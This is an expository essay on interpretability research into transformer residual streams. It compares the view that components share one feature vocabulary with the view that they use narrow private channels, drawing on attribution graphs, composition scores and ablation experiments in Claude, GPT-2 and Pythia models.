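The residual stream would carry a shared code in the most literal sense if there were one list of features, each with its own direction, and any component could add or detect any feature. *Residual Matrix Transformers* (2025) describes the stream this way, as a "memory bus" where layers store and access features. Much of the evidence comes from researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) even say that a Claude model in a sense translates concepts into a common "universal mental language".

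### Activations as sums of features

The view starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) give it two parts: networks represent features as directions, and each activation is a sum of those directions, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. Real activations never fit such a sum exactly, so in practice there is also an error term:

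$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

The vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and is the same for every text. The number $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, which is zero when the feature is absent, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the remainder that the features don't account for.

The equation alone is a weak claim, because you could write any stream vector in GPT-2 small as an exact sum of 768 fixed directions by using the axes. The substantial claims are that only a few of a very large number of features are active at once, and that each $f_i$ varies with one property of the text or of the computation.

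A later component can then read feature $i$ by taking the dot product of the stream with a suitable direction. If it uses $d_i$ itself, and $d_i$ has length one, it receives

$$d_i\cdot x = f_i(x) + \sum_{j\neq i} f_j(x)\,(d_i\cdot d_j) + d_i\cdot\varepsilon(x)$$

The middle term is interference from overlapping features. In 768 dimensions, fifty other features with strength one and random directions typically shift the reading by a little over a quarter, so a component that ignores readings below 0.5 would usually detect correctly whether a feature of strength one is present. A component can sometimes do better by tilting the direction it reads along away from the overlapping features, as the probe that recovered writer A's message did. Masip and colleagues say that a perfect reading requires $d_i$ to be at right angles to every other feature. That is slightly too strong, because tilting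 can sometimes give a perfect reading without this, though never when the other features span the whole stream.

Masip and colleagues also analyse a toy model that suggests why writers and readers might end up using the same directions. In this model, each training step moves a feature's direction along the reader's direction, and moves the reader's direction along a weighted sum of the features. They conclude that training pulls the two towards each other. When there are several readers, the change to a feature is the sum of their contributions, so they jointly shape one direction. However, the model assumes a list of features, so it can't show that real networks have one.

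### How a dictionary is trained

Nobody knows the directions $d_i$ in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large collection of recorded activations. It gives each feature an encoder direction $e_i$, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

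Gradient descent then adjusts both sets of directions, and the thresholds $b_i$, to make this loss small:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity. The researcher chooses the number of features and the weight $\lambda$. The researcher also fixes the length of each $d_i$ at one, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty just by shrinking every activation and lengthening the directions to match. Training uses no labels. After training, someone looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and names it.

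The penalty matters because many dictionaries reconstruct equally well. In the earlier example of a stream with two writers, one adds multiples of $(1,\,0)$ and the other adds multiples of $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Suppose that usually only one writes at a time, at strength one. A dictionary of the two axes reconstructs everything, with a penalty of 1 for the first writer's vector and $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$ for the second's. A dictionary of the writers' own directions also reconstructs everything, but the penalty is 1 for either vector, so training favours it.

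This is the main reason to hope that a sparse dictionary recovers directions the network uses. It depends on the assumption that the network builds each activation from a few parts. If that assumption is false, training still returns a dictionary. A separate worry, discussed later, is that two training runs on the same activations return different dictionaries.

### From features to attribution graphs

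A sparse autoencoder describes the stream at one place and leaves open how features there lead to features further on. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address this with a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the MLP layers do. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

$$a_i = \text{JumpReLU}(e_i\cdot x^{\ell_i}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{i:\ \ell_i\le \ell} a_i\, d_i^{\ell}$$

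Here $\ell_i$ is the layer where feature $i$ reads, $a_i$ is its activation, $d_i^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss is again the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vectors, then passes the result through a function that levels off at one. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their strengths.

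Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. They replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder and tested the modified model on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The most likely next token stayed the same on half of these prompts.

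To study a single prompt, they correct this replacement by adding back the reconstruction error at each layer and position, and by holding the attention fractions and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Apart from each feature's threshold, everything in it is now linear, so the input to any feature is a sum of separate contributions.

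An attribution graph shows those contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the candidate output tokens, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contribute to features that favour that word's initial in the right position, and those features contribute to others that favour "DAG". Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers delete the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output and group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

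Part of every edge is the same for all prompts. If feature $s$ writes to the stream and feature $t$ reads it later at the same position, the virtual weight between them is the writer's decoder direction dotted with the reader's encoder direction:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

The decoder vectors are summed because a cross-layer feature writes at several layers before $t$ reads. With a summed decoder vector of $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and an encoder direction of $(1,\,0)$, the virtual weight is 0.6, so an activation of 2 contributes 1.2 to $t$'s input. The full edge also includes whatever attention heads carry from $s$ to $t$. Elhage and colleagues defined virtual weights between layers, and here they are computed between single features.

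If features were a clean vocabulary, a list of virtual weights would show which items each reader responds to, for every text at once. The lists turn out to be messy. Ameisen and colleagues took a feature that favours naming a game and looked at its strongest virtual weights, and many led to features with no clear relation to games. Superposition produces accidental connections like these even between features that are never active together. The researchers then multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

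$$V'_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

Many more of the top connections then made sense. But some had almost no virtual weight, so the new ranking depends heavily on which features occur together in text. It also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active alongside it.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

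The best-known experiment for this view tests whether a model uses the same features for the same meaning in different languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English, French and Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The French prompt was *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, and the model continued with "grand".

The three attribution graphs had much the same structure. Features for smallness and for antonyms led to features that favour a word for "large". Other features tracked the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French, and led to features for the right word in that language. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers had labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three graphs after the minor nodes were deleted.

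They then changed the operation, the operand and the language separately, each time suppressing one group of features and activating another in its place.

| Part changed | Place of the swap | Replacement features | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation, from antonym to synonym | Middle layers, last token | Found on an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's own language |
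| Operand, from "small" to "hot" | Early layers, on the word for "small" | Found on the English prompt with "hot" in place of "small" | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's own language |
| Language | First few layers, last token | Features that detect the new language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

When the researchers swapped the operation, the later features for "large" became less active while earlier features did not change. However, the swap required unnaturally strong activation. The researchers activated the synonym features at six times their level on the synonym prompt, and the output switched at about four times the prompt level in all three languages. The antonym and synonym features also didn't point in opposite directions, since every antonym encoder direction had a positive dot product with every synonym encoder direction.

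This is strong evidence of fixedness. Features found on an English prompt produced the appropriate French and Chinese words, which is hard to explain if each language has its own signals. The count of 20 out of 27 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only features that the researchers had already put into multilingual groups. A broader test used paragraphs on many topics and Claude's French and Chinese translations of them. For each pair of languages, Lindsey and colleagues divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and compared the result with that for unrelated paragraphs. Overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low in the first and last ones. It was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially for languages with different alphabets. Anthropic's public summary cautiously describes this as "a degree of conceptual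 universality".

The swaps also meet the criterion of use, since they changed later computation in a specific and predictable way. The sixfold strength is a reason for some caution, because a very large vector can push later components into states that never occur in ordinary runs. But such a disturbance would be more likely to produce nonsense than the correct French synonym.

It is less clear that the features have determinate meanings. The responses of later features support the label "antonym" over, say, "adjective about size", but the researchers chose the labels and the groups, and the groups aren't quite neutral between languages. The features for "large" connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to words in other languages, which depend more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues call English the default output, so "large, in English unless something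 else intervenes" may describe these features better than "large".

The experiment gives the least support to the claim that components share features. It changes whole groups of features and mostly measures the effect on the final word, so it doesn't count how many heads or neurons respond to the antonym features. It also doesn't identify the components that write them, because a transcoder feature stands in for an unknown number of neurons. The features reach across layers partly because the method allows each one to write to all later MLP layers.

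### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say the cases they published are the successes. The transcoder for Haiku used 235 active features per token on average and still left a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The one for the 18-layer model used 88 and left about 11.5%. These errors may be tolerable on ordinary prompts, but when Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, which represents computation that the transcoder's features did not capture.

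The features in a dictionary can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features also became more specialised as the dictionary grew. They work around this by grouping features by hand, but whether the network appears to have one signal for "during" still depends on the size of the dictionary.

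Attention was the largest gap in the graphs. Because the attention fractions are held fixed, a graph can show what a head copied but not why it attended where it did. In the antonym prompts, the antonym features act mainly by changing where heads attend, so the graphs didn't show the most interesting step.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled in part of it. A head's score for attending from position $q$ to position $p$ is a product of the two stream vectors, so if both are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

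$$\text{score}(q,p) = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_p)\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. On the French prompt, a limited set of heads performed the step from "small" to "large", and query-side features for "opposite" helped determine where those heads attended. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model stopped predicting "grand" and shifted towards "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". This result provides some of the evidence of sharing that the first experiment lacked, because it identifies particular heads that respond to the "opposite" features.

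The method explains scores one position at a time, and doesn't automatically find why a head didn't attend to other positions. Kamath and colleagues also went back to sparse autoencoders to use it, and so lost the linear treatment of MLP layers.

In 2026 this work became available in public tools. The research group OpenMOSS built replacement models that include interpretable attention as well as transcoders, and Neuronpedia, an online interpretability platform, now generates graphs from them for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model than the leading ones. Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether strengthening it will change the model's behaviour. The update presents such results as preliminary. If this one holds up, the texts that activate a feature don't fully show what it does. The same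 problem comes up later with features that look alike but connect to different later parts of the network.

### Hewitt's objection

People often defend this view by pointing to the architecture. The stream is a sum, the argument goes, so it is linear, and it is therefore natural for directions to carry meanings. John Hewitt, who with Percy Liang introduced control tasks for probes, rejects this in a note called *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. It is certainly a sum of the vectors that earlier layers added. But suppose you add a vector $v$ after layer $q$, as researchers do when they strengthen a feature. Every layer after $q$ now receives a different input and writes something different. If $c_j$ is what layer $j$ wrote before and $c'_j$ what it writes now, the stream at a later layer becomes

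$$h' = h + v + \sum_{j>q}\,(c'_j - c_j)$$

and nothing in the architecture makes the last term simple. Take one neuron that subtracts 1.5 from its reading and applies a ReLU. If the stream gives it a reading of 1, it writes nothing. Raise the reading by 1 and it writes with strength 0.5; raise it by 2 and it writes with strength 1.5. Doubling the added vector has tripled the neuron's response.

Hewitt adds that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, because each layer's state is a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with weight one on the latest and zero on the others. Every neural network would have deep linearity by this definition.

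He considers the reply that each layer at least reads the stream linearly, and answers that starting with a linear step doesn't make a function any more linear. He says much the same about writing to the stream, partly because normalisation intervenes. The normalisation point doesn't apply to GPT-2, which normalises only what a layer reads, but what its neurons write still depends nonlinearly on the input.

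The objection succeeds against the argument from architecture, because a transformer with random weights has the same additive stream and linear first steps, and nobody would say it has a vocabulary. The linear first step also does not settle whether different neurons respond to the same directions or whether those directions mean anything.

Attribution graphs have the same problem, because they are linear only when attention and normalisation are held fixed at their values for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues measured the resulting error by making the same change in the linearised version and in the real model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The discrepancies then grew substantially from layer to layer, as you would expect from Hewitt's argument.

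The transcoder can also misdescribe the model's steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for the two places reinforcing each other through several layers, while the cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in layer 1. If the model does work through the chain, the shorter graph is wrong about how it gets the answer. A February 2026 post listed on GreaterWrong makes this criticism more generally in its title, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

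Hewitt says he isn't attacking the linear representation hypothesis. He accepts that adding vectors to the residual stream often changes high-level behaviour in the intended way, and suggests that residual connections may make functions of this kind easier to learn. But he argues that such methods have to be justified by their results.

### Results that don't depend on the architecture

The antonym swaps are results of this kind. Ameisen and colleagues also used the graphs to predict how much one feature influences a later one, then removed the earlier feature from the real model and measured the effect. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features influence which others, though they are poor at predicting a change's exact effect several layers later.

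Arithmetic gives perhaps the best evidence for fixedness, because researchers can check a feature against every possible input. Haiku has a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and the feature is active just before the model predicts it. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model evidently uses the feature for the same sum in a citation as in a plain addition problem.

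The addition features also serve two purposes, which makes them closer to a shared vocabulary than signals with a single fixed effect would be. In the expression "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards outputting "9". Together with features that indicate an unfinished calculation, they also contribute to the steps that lead to 27.

Even in arithmetic, however, Ameisen and colleagues at first misread a "6 plus 9" feature as a feature for sums ending in 5, because they looked only at the texts where it was active. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusals, where nobody can list all the inputs.

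Other swaps suggest that features are only partly interchangeable. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but when Lindsey and colleagues replaced its Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". Features for some places that aren't US states also worked as replacements, but they needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism for producing state capitals. The components that read "Texas" may therefore respond to places in general or mainly to states, and we can't tell which from the final answer alone.

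## The view that components use channels of their own

A swapped feature can change the model's next word even if only one later component responds to it, so most of what components write might matter to very few others. On this view, the residual stream carries many narrow channels, each a subspace of a few dimensions through which a particular writer affects a particular reader. The writer's directions have to match the reader's, but another pair can use different directions to represent the same information. For example, the heads that help choose a verb might read whether a noun is plural from one direction, while the heads that help choose a pronoun read it from another, just as separate pairs of players in a signalling game can settle on different signals.

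The residual stream has room for separate channels only if they are narrow. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each of which can write to 64 dimensions of the stream. The stream has 768 dimensions, so the twelve heads of a single layer would fill it if each used all 64 and none overlapped. But if a typical channel takes up only one or two dimensions, hundreds can fit at right angles to one another, and many more if they overlap slightly.

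### Scoring a connection from the weights

Researchers can look for channels without running the model, by comparing a writer's output weights with a reader's input weights. Elhage and colleagues introduced the usual measure, the composition score, in 2021:

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

Here $W$ is the writer's matrix, $R$ is the reader's, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. When the writer is a head, $W$ is the product of its output and value weights. When the reader is a head that reads through its keys, $R$ is the product of its query and key weights, because a key direction that no query matches has no effect on attention.

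For two neurons, $R$ is a single read direction $r$ and $W$ a single write direction $w$, so the formula reduces to the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

$$C = \frac{|r\cdot w|}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert} = |\cos\theta|$$

In the earlier example with two writers and two readers, the four scores are:

| | Reader 1, along (1, 0) | Reader 2, along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Writer A, along (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
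| Writer B, along (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The 0.6 is the overlap that mixed B's message into reader 1's input. The score is the same whether that overlap is useful or just a side effect of limited space.

Whether 0.6 is high depends on the number of dimensions. The squared coordinates of a vector of length one add up to one. If the vector's direction is random, no coordinate is favoured, so each squared coordinate averages $1/d$ in $d$ dimensions. $C^2$ for two random directions therefore also averages $1/d$. In two dimensions, this corresponds to a score of about 0.71, so 0.6 is unremarkable. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, it corresponds to a score of 0.036, and 0.6 would be nearly seventeen times that.

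Wang proves that the same average holds for matrices of any size, because $C^2$ is always a weighted average of squared cosines:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\,q_\ell\,\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

The weight $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared strength that lies on its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ is the same share for the writer's $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between these two directions.

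This makes the score hard to interpret for whole heads. Suppose a head writes equally strongly along 64 directions, and a neuron reads exactly one of them. Then $C^2$ is 1/64 and the score is 0.125. Two heads whose 64 directions match perfectly, with equal strengths, also score 0.125. So the score for a pair of heads doesn't distinguish a narrow channel from a broad one.

### Channels in the name task

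The best-known evidence for narrow channels comes from *Talking Heads*, in which Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick mainly studied GPT-2 small. They started from the name task on which Makelov and colleagues tested DAS, where "John" occurs twice and the model should answer "Mary". Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 read the output of a duplicate-token head in layer 3 through their values. They then write the signal about the repeated name, which changes the query of a mover head in layer 9. As a result, the mover head attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

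The composition score didn't reliably rank heads known to interact above random ones. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick therefore used singular value decomposition to break each head's matrix into a sum of 64 parts, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. When they scored the parts separately, a few stood out. In one inhibition head in layer 8, a single part scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to the mover head. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant part each, while the duplicate-token head had two parts that connected strongly to the inhibition heads. The query channels therefore had one dimension each, and the value channel had two.

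They found no comparable key channel. In the connection from a previous-token head to the keys of an induction head, no part of the previous-token head stood out. But Wang, using the score for whole heads, found that this head was the top-ranked key writer into all five of GPT-2 small's main induction heads. Both results would hold if this connection is strong but uses many dimensions, which would mean that not every channel is narrow.

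In the intact model, the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John" averaged about 0.7. Removing the dominant part of one inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14%. The difference was 0.3 when the researchers kept only the dominant part of every inhibition head, but 0.04 when they kept only the part along which each head writes most strongly. An investigator who looked only at a head's largest outputs would therefore miss the channel.

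The researchers also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a point on the channel's line. A large value in one direction made the mover head avoid the first name, and a large value in the other made it avoid the second, regardless of which names the sentence contained. The signal therefore encodes only a name's position. Patching these channels between prompts reduced the model's preference for the right name by 97.5% and changed its answer 35% of the time. Makelov and colleagues got a similar reduction using the direction they derived from the reading heads, so two quite different methods support a low-dimensional signal here.

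### Positions in a list

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick then tried a task with more than two candidates. A prompt lists several objects to buy, then mentions all but one of them in a new order, and the model has to name the missing one. GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows and tends to choose the last object.

Moving along a single inhibition channel could direct the mover head only to the first or last object. The researchers combined channels from three heads into a three-dimensional space and tested a grid of points covering it. Different regions of the space made the mover head attend to different positions in the list. The regions for the middle objects were wedges between those for the first and last. With about nine or ten objects, the wedges became small and started to break up.

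Setting the three channels to the region for the correct object raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. Accuracy on eight-object lists reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy on four-object lists. The researchers used the position of the correct answer to choose the region, so the model didn't get better at solving the task by itself. But the result shows that later components can use a position in this space to select an object, and that part of the original failure comes from the signal they receive.

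This is good evidence that the model uses the signal, and fairly good evidence that the signal means a position. It also suggests that the channels aren't completely private. Several inhibition heads write position signals, and the researchers found that their choice of mover head as the reader made little difference. In ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are mostly active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. So the signal appears in more than one task and has several writers and readers, though far fewer than an item in a general vocabulary would have.

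The researchers couldn't tell from the weights alone what a channel carries. Using decomposed scores, they found another head in layer 8 with a strong connection to the mover head. This head attends to plausible continuations. For example, it attends from "eating" to an earlier "pork", but much less from "drinking" to "pork". Adding its output to the stream slightly increased the mover head's attention to such words on average, but the effect was inconsistent across examples.

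### Signals that depend on the input

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick chose one or two parts of a head by hand and treated them as the channel. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, let the choice depend on the prompt. They also used the name task in GPT-2 small, but decomposed the reading head's query-key matrix. This splits a head's score for attending from one token to another into a sum of up to 64 terms, one for each pair of query and key directions.

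Most of the terms roughly cancel. Franco and Crovella treated the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise and kept the rest. If five terms were 6, 4, 1, 0.5 and −1.5, the last three would cancel and the first two would count as the signal. They usually kept twenty terms or fewer, and often just two or three. They then measured how much each earlier head had contributed along the directions that remained. The method requires only one run of the model, so it avoids backup heads becoming active after an ablation.

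The important directions changed with the input, so a reader has a set of directions, and different inputs use different small subsets of it. This still fits the idea of narrow communication, but it makes a fixed list of channels, one per pair of heads, look too simple.

Franco and Crovella start from the observation that most earlier heads write something into the query or key subspace of each later head, which fits poorly with the idea of neatly separated channels. Their method discards contributions that have little effect on the attention score, so the few clean channels it finds depend partly on their rule for what counts as noise. However, they found that the remaining connections generally affected the model's performance on the task.

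*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) develops this approach further. It isolates the earlier contributions that cause a head to attend from one particular token to another, and it includes token embeddings and MLP layers as possible sources. Many of the resulting signals can be described briefly in ordinary language, so people might be able to understand a signal even if few components read it.

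### A map of possible connections

All of this work started from a task that researchers already understood. Wang instead scored every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The scores cover attention heads, individual MLP neurons, the embeddings and the unembedding. GPT-2 small has about 630 million pairs, but the calculation takes only 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card because it avoids building the full matrices.

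To judge whether a score is unusual, Wang imagines rotating one of the two components at random while keeping its strengths fixed. The average of $C^2$ is then $1/d$, and its spread also has an exact formula, so each pair gets a standard score:

$$z = \frac{C^2 - 1/d}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[C^2]}}$$

Depending on the model, 70% to 89% of head pairs were at least two standard deviations from chance. In models with random weights, about 5% were.

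Many of these pairs were below chance. Wang calls them avoidant, because the writer's output directions are closer to a right angle with the reader's input directions than random ones would be. The three ways in which a head can read differed markedly in GPT-2 small:

| How the later head reads | Pairs well above chance | Pairs well below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Through its keys | 55% | 34% |
| Through its queries | 61% | 27% |
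| Through its values | 25% | 65% |

The avoidant pairs are this result's best evidence for separate channels. They appear later in training than the strong connections. In the smallest Pythia model, 61% of pairs that connect through keys were well above chance after a thousand steps and none were well below it. By the end of training, 27% were below. Wang doesn't know why avoidance is most common for values. Perhaps training keeps heads from copying information they don't need, but a score computed from weights can't confirm this.

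The evidence for selective connections is clearer for neurons. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of neurons in which one could write to the other, and most of them score close to chance. But 140,927 pairs, or about one in 4,400, score at least 0.2, compared with 14 expected by chance. The 2,066 pairs that score at least 0.5 also tend to be active together on ordinary text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

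The results for heads need more caution. A large $z$ means that a connection is unlikely to be random, but it may still be weak. Trained components may also align only because they all use certain common directions. Wang recognises that trained weights should differ greatly from the random baseline, and uses a stricter one to select individual connections. Wang compares each pair with others of the same kind that are separated by the same number of layers, and aims for at most 5% false positives among the selected connections. In GPT-2 small, this selects 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections between heads, or 3.7%. Each pair of heads counts three times among the candidates, once each for keys, queries and values.

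### Ablating a group of heads

Wang then used a standard algorithm to divide the connected heads into groups with many internal links. It produced five groups, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. Many links also ran between groups. The modularity, the share of links inside groups minus the share expected by chance, was 0.283.

One group of 30 heads contained all five of the main induction heads. To test the group, Wang gave GPT-2 small 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In the intact model, it was 12.40 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm).

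Ablating the 30 heads removed 94.7% of this gain, while ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51 nats, so the damage was fairly specific to copying.

Removing all five induction heads should damage induction however the other 25 members were chosen, so removing only those 25 is a more informative test. This destroyed 72.9% of the gain, compared with a median of 2.8% for matched controls. Removing only the previous-token head, one of the 25, destroyed 1.9%, and removing only the other 24 destroyed 13.5%, which was within the range of random controls. The large effect appears only when all 25 are removed together, which would make sense if several heads can supply the information that the induction heads need, so that the remaining ones compensate when some are missing. If so, induction depends on a signal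 that several heads can write, which is a limited form of sharing.

Wang repeated the experiment in five other models, with mixed results. Each percentage is the share of the induction gain that was destroyed. The controls come from a new random draw, so the control values for GPT-2 small differ slightly from the figure above.

| Model | Heads in the group | Five induction heads removed | Whole group removed | Controls matched by layer | Controls matched only by size |
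|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium gives the clearest confirmation. In GPT-2 large, the ablation also raised loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, and in GPT-Neo, random ablations did nearly as much damage as the chosen one. The high control figure for Pythia-2.8B is less worrying, because the group contains so many heads (443 of 1,024) that half of the heads in the layer-matched controls came from it. However, a group that large is too broad to count as a narrow channel.

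These experiments also test only one ability and one of the five groups in GPT-2 small. A map of weights shows which components could affect each other, as Wang says, but not which ones do on a particular text. For example, a component with perfectly aligned output weights sends nothing if its activation is zero.

### Directions that many components use

Some of Wang's results count against the idea that communication is mainly private. Most heads in the first two layers of GPT-2 small produce output that many later heads read. Heads and neurons in every layer also read the token embedding more than chance would predict, so information about the current word seems to be widely available. Fewer heads read the position embedding. Those in the second and third layers do, but almost all the others avoid it.

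Wang also looked for directions that matter to the whole model, by adding up how strongly all the attention heads, the embeddings and the unembedding connect to each direction. From the ten directions with the highest totals, Wang selected the two most closely tied to position relative to word identity, because induction depends on where a word occurred before. Deleting these two directions from the stream at every layer removed 82 to 96% of the induction gain in six models, while deleting two random ones removed at most 3%. The six exclude GPT-Neo, because even random deletions removed most of its induction gain.

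The paper correctly calls this subspace "induction-critical", but deleting it also raised loss on ordinary text, by amounts ranging from 1.3 nats in GPT-2 large to 9.7 in Pythia-2.8B. After a rise of 1.3 nats, the model assigns the correct next token about a quarter of its former probability, as a geometric average. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a total loss of about 10.8 nats, so an increase of 9.7 leaves very little of the model's ability to predict text, and induction would be unlikely to survive it.

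The comparison with other deletions is more favourable for the GPT-2 models. Removing the two directions along which activations vary most raised their loss on ordinary text by 3.4 to 7.7 nats, while removing Wang's pair raised it by 1.3 to 3.4. In the Pythia models, both deletions caused severe general damage. These experiments therefore support the claim that a few directions are important to many components. They don't isolate a private channel for induction, because the whole model depends on these directions.

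### The same information in different directions

A more direct test is to check whether several components that write the same information use the same directions. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) does this for five heads that write a token's position into a 768-dimensional stream. Each head's position signal occupies about two dimensions, or roughly a plane. The paper measures the overlap between two heads' planes on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical). Random planes score about 0.004.

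One pair of heads scored 0.61, so they use much the same directions. Another pair scored 0.02, which is above chance but leaves the two planes almost separate. A component that reads the signal from one head in that pair would receive almost nothing from the other, even though both signals carry position. The five heads therefore seem to share a code for position only in part. Removing the position signals from all five heads' outputs increased the model's loss by 0.0117 nats, which is small but 38 times the effect of the control ablations, so the model does use the information.

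Results from a much smaller network suggest that the MLP reads from one channel and writes to another, though it shares each with another component. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. The network's residual stream has 128 dimensions. The directions that attention writes to closely matched those that the MLP reads from, with an average alignment of 0.923, where 1 means identical. The directions that the MLP writes to also matched those that the unembedding reads from, at 0.885. But the alignment between the MLP's own read and write directions was only 0.330, and random subspaces of the same size would average a little under 0.3.

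The high figures show that each stage reads what the previous stage writes, which must happen whether components share a vocabulary or use private channels. Alignment between attention and the MLP was equally high in networks that had not grokked. The paper also compares whole layers here, so the figures don't show whether individual heads and neurons inside them use separate directions. The low figure for the MLP is more informative, because it means the network largely switches from one set of directions to another partway through. It wouldn't need to switch if its vocabulary stayed the same from layer to layer.

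All of these comparisons treat a head, a neuron or a layer as the unit that communicates. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) question that choice in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, parameter decomposition, splits a model's weight matrices into many simple pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. It looks for pieces of which only a few are needed on any given input. Removing any combination of the others must leave the output unchanged, even when an algorithm chooses the combination to change the output as much as possible. This requirement rules out pieces that reproduce the output only when all the others are absent.

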